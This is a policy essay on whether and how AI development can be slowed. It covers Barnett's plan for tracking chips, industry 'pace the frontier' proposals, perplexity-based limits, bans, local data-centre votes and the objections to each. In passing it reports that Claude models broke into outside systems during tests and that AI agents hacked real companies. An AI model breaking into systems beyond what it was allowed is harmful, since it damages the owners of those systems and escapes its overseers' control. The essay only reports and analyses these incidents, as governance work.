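The plan works only if nobody has yet trained what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model. The term covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. Once somebody has trained one, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as the training, and a few chips anywhere might be enough to run it.

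Barnett describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder or impossible and rates how easily people could reverse each of them.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new methods that need far less computing; the creation, release or independent spread of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; more widespread chip-making; training across many small clusters; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
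| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Chips are the most concrete problem. Smugglers leave no records for inspectors to follow, and a government that expects a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open its military data centres. Most AI chips are still in large American facilities, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. The important figure is the absolute number of chips that nobody can trace. If 2% of 20 million chips went missing, that would be 400,000, several times what a frontier training run needs.

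Those chips would be of limited use if they had to be in one building, but *distributed training* spreads a training run over many small clusters, each of which might be below the size that inspectors look for. Both frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to train this way efficiently.

More efficient algorithms weaken the limit even if no chip goes missing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, 100 chips of the same kind could be enough a little over six years from now at the slow end of that range, or about 20 months from now at the fast end. Governments could lower the limit as this happened, but they would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

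They could also try to slow the research itself. Barnett thinks this might be feasible for now, because relatively few people can advance the frontier and inspectors could interview them regularly. This approach would stop working if AI systems did the research. Those systems could also advance the research using chips that only run models, which the plan would otherwise leave alone.

If a government acted too late, ordering a company to delete its model would not be enough. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

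The concentration of chip-making and the research on distributed training are well documented, but the paper's 15 ratings are one researcher's judgement, and an estimate that runs from 3 to 60 gives little indication of how long the window will stay open. Barnett accepts that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance and treats this as a reason to act early. This reasoning is close to Collingridge's, and it is open to Croy's objection that people who can't tell how likely they are to need an option can't tell how much to give up for it.

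Barnett's answer is that the first steps are fairly cheap, and none of them would stop AI development:

- Find existing stocks of AI chips, and require new chips to report their location.
- Keep chip-making concentrated, partly through export controls on the equipment.
- Develop monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attack by a state.
- Make AI companies report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and protect employees who speak up.
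- Begin talks with China, perhaps by exchanging information about data centres.

Most of these measures look less burdensome than a ban. But Barnett also wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer these buyers towards renting computing power from large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to count, but it would also make many firms more dependent on a few providers.

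### The case for ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take almost the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread about as gradually. They distinguish the invention of a method from its development into products and its spread among users, and say that each happens at its own speed. In a set of slides on the same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of a product, and stresses how large the gap between the two can be.

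Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, the use of AI lags decades behind what it can do. Hospitals, insurers, courts and regulators slow its adoption, which gives them time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that reduce uncertainty about AI and build *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

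If they are right, Barnett is worrying about the wrong stage. A few firms could invent something dangerous, but the important decisions would come later, when thousands of organisations chose whether and how to use it.

The figures on office work mostly support the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper discusses a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Gallup's figures, published in January 2026, fit this too, since far more American workers used AI occasionally than every day. Use is widespread but still fairly shallow, as Paul David's account of the electric motor would suggest.

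The companies that build AI are a clear exception. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that within four years AI went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies. Both sources come from one company, and the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but this is hardly a lag of decades. AI companies need no regulator's approval to use their own product, they can test code quickly, and their staff understand the tools unusually well.

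This exception matters because automated AI research would have the effect Barnett fears even if it spread to only a handful of firms. Some harm can also occur before a product has customers. The Claude models that broke into outside systems did so during tests. Slow diffusion therefore gives hospitals and schools time to decide what to do with AI, but gives much less protection against failures inside a laboratory.

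*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a technology's effects can arrive gradually at first even if the technology is not continuous with earlier ones. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, the case against drastic measures does not extend to laws on the harms that generative AI is already doing, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Time also helps only if somebody uses it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled, although this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. States have done more. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued in September by the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, describes recent reports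 of AI agents hacking real companies as a "warning shot".

### Attempts to slow the leading companies

Most of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the industry. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (described in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

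The letter concerned invention, where restraint is most plausible because there are few producers. But a second condition was missing, that slowing down should bring little competitive disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. The signers were also asking only for tools that could make a slowdown possible, not yet for a slowdown itself.

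Amodei went further in September, and on 30 November he published a plan for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A law would apply to every American competitor, so restraint should put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

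Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. The company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Both choices go against its commercial interest. But 14 days is between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei wants in law, and the difference gives some idea of how much a company will slow down when its rivals don't have to.

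The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer absurdly small. Häggström supposes that AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous once it began to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. The legal version would add about 12 to 18 months, which might be enough to learn something useful about the models, though nobody has shown how much time that takes.

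So far, AI companies have agreed only to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the main labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and that by early December there were no new laws or real enforcement.

### What a limit would measure

On the same day as Amodei's plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different one in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that companies should limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that each company should have to show its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next limit. This too is an attempt to control invention, and it depends heavily on others being able to check who is complying.

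OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as a measure. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next piece of a word). Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are:

perplexity = e^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If p is always 1/8, the loss is 2.08 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Companies might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below some value until they could monitor such models properly.

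If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, a limit on computing no longer stops it, but a limit based on the finished model's perplexity would still apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR that makes roughly this point.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity would make a poor limit on its own. Perplexity leaves out the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by making attempts that are scored. Kaplan thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning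 instead.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress such a limit would miss. Among open-weight models that reason step by step, those with the same perplexity still improved over time at 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models (margin of error 35% to 75%). So if the best models gained 10 points a year on an index of ability, a perplexity limit would still have let through about 5. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. With pretraining capped, the companies would probably put more effort into everything else, so the limit could be expected to slow them by half at most.

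Anthropic has proposed publishing other measures, such as the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). These seem more informative than any single number but harder for an outsider to verify, which is presumably why Anthropic wants evaluators inside the companies.

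### Bans and local votes

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Like the companies' plans, the bill targets invention and could be enforceable because there are so few producers.

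The bill lacks agreement from other countries, and perhaps a substitute for the AI it would ban. CFC makers could sell other chemicals. If AI without the banned traits could do most of what people want, companies would have less reason to resist. But the magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

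Voters have had more immediate success against data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures on the subject in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and nearly all of them went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

A data centre meets several of the conditions for restraint well. The neighbours can see it, so a company can hardly build one in secret. But a company that loses a vote can look for land in another county or country, so each vote affects where computing happens much more than whether it does. Many such votes could still slow invention by making sites scarce and expensive. Few of these voters were trying to decide the future of AI, though, and an unintended slowdown would be closer to drift than to control.

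Schools have tried to control the use of AI. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students. Teachers can enforce these rules in the classroom, as they do with phones, but homework is much harder to police because a pupil can ask a chatbot at home and copy out the answer by hand. A ban could also deprive some pupils of useful help. A Stanford review found that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither helped consistently.

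### Why some people think steering would do harm

One objection to a slowdown is that it delays benefits. Suppose AI would eventually produce a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria does, and a slowdown delays the cure by three months. Then 150,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 2 in 100,000. The required reduction would be larger for a general slowdown, which would delay many cures at once, and nobody knows whether three months would reduce the risk at all. People who think the risk is negligible can therefore reasonably regard even a short delay as harmful.

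Another objection is that rules protect the firms already ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. He made a similar complaint in October about a draft bill that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier AI, and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

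Sacks and Barnett worry about opposite failures of a fixed limit on computing, and both could be right. More start-ups with harmless products will cross the limit as computing gets cheaper, while dangerous models could stay under it because they will need less computing as algorithms improve. Raising the limit would spare more of the start-ups but also miss more of the dangerous models.

Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious of the leading firms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that rules can change what companies do. But Karpf notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. This is a reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad, since a plan that serves a company's interests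 can still reduce a danger.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This spares small firms the cost of getting approval in advance, and it lets courts judge actual harm instead of guesses about future harm. It should work fairly well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay, and it provides no way to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

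The most influential objection in Washington to slowing AI development is probably that it would help China. Amodei partly shares this objection, and rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. If Mechanize's view of technology is right, restraint by one country would only change who built powerful AI first.

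An agreement with China would answer this objection, and there has been a little progress towards one. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he also wants to keep export controls on chips, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that it will be hard to get China to accept this combination. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limits.

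China might see a limit on training in the same way as long as it has fewer chips. Export controls also help keep chips traceable, as Barnett wants, so lifting the controls to win China's agreement could make the agreement harder to enforce. Even deep distrust need not rule out inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties. But those inspectors were counting missiles, and AI models would be harder to track because they can be copied onto a portable drive.
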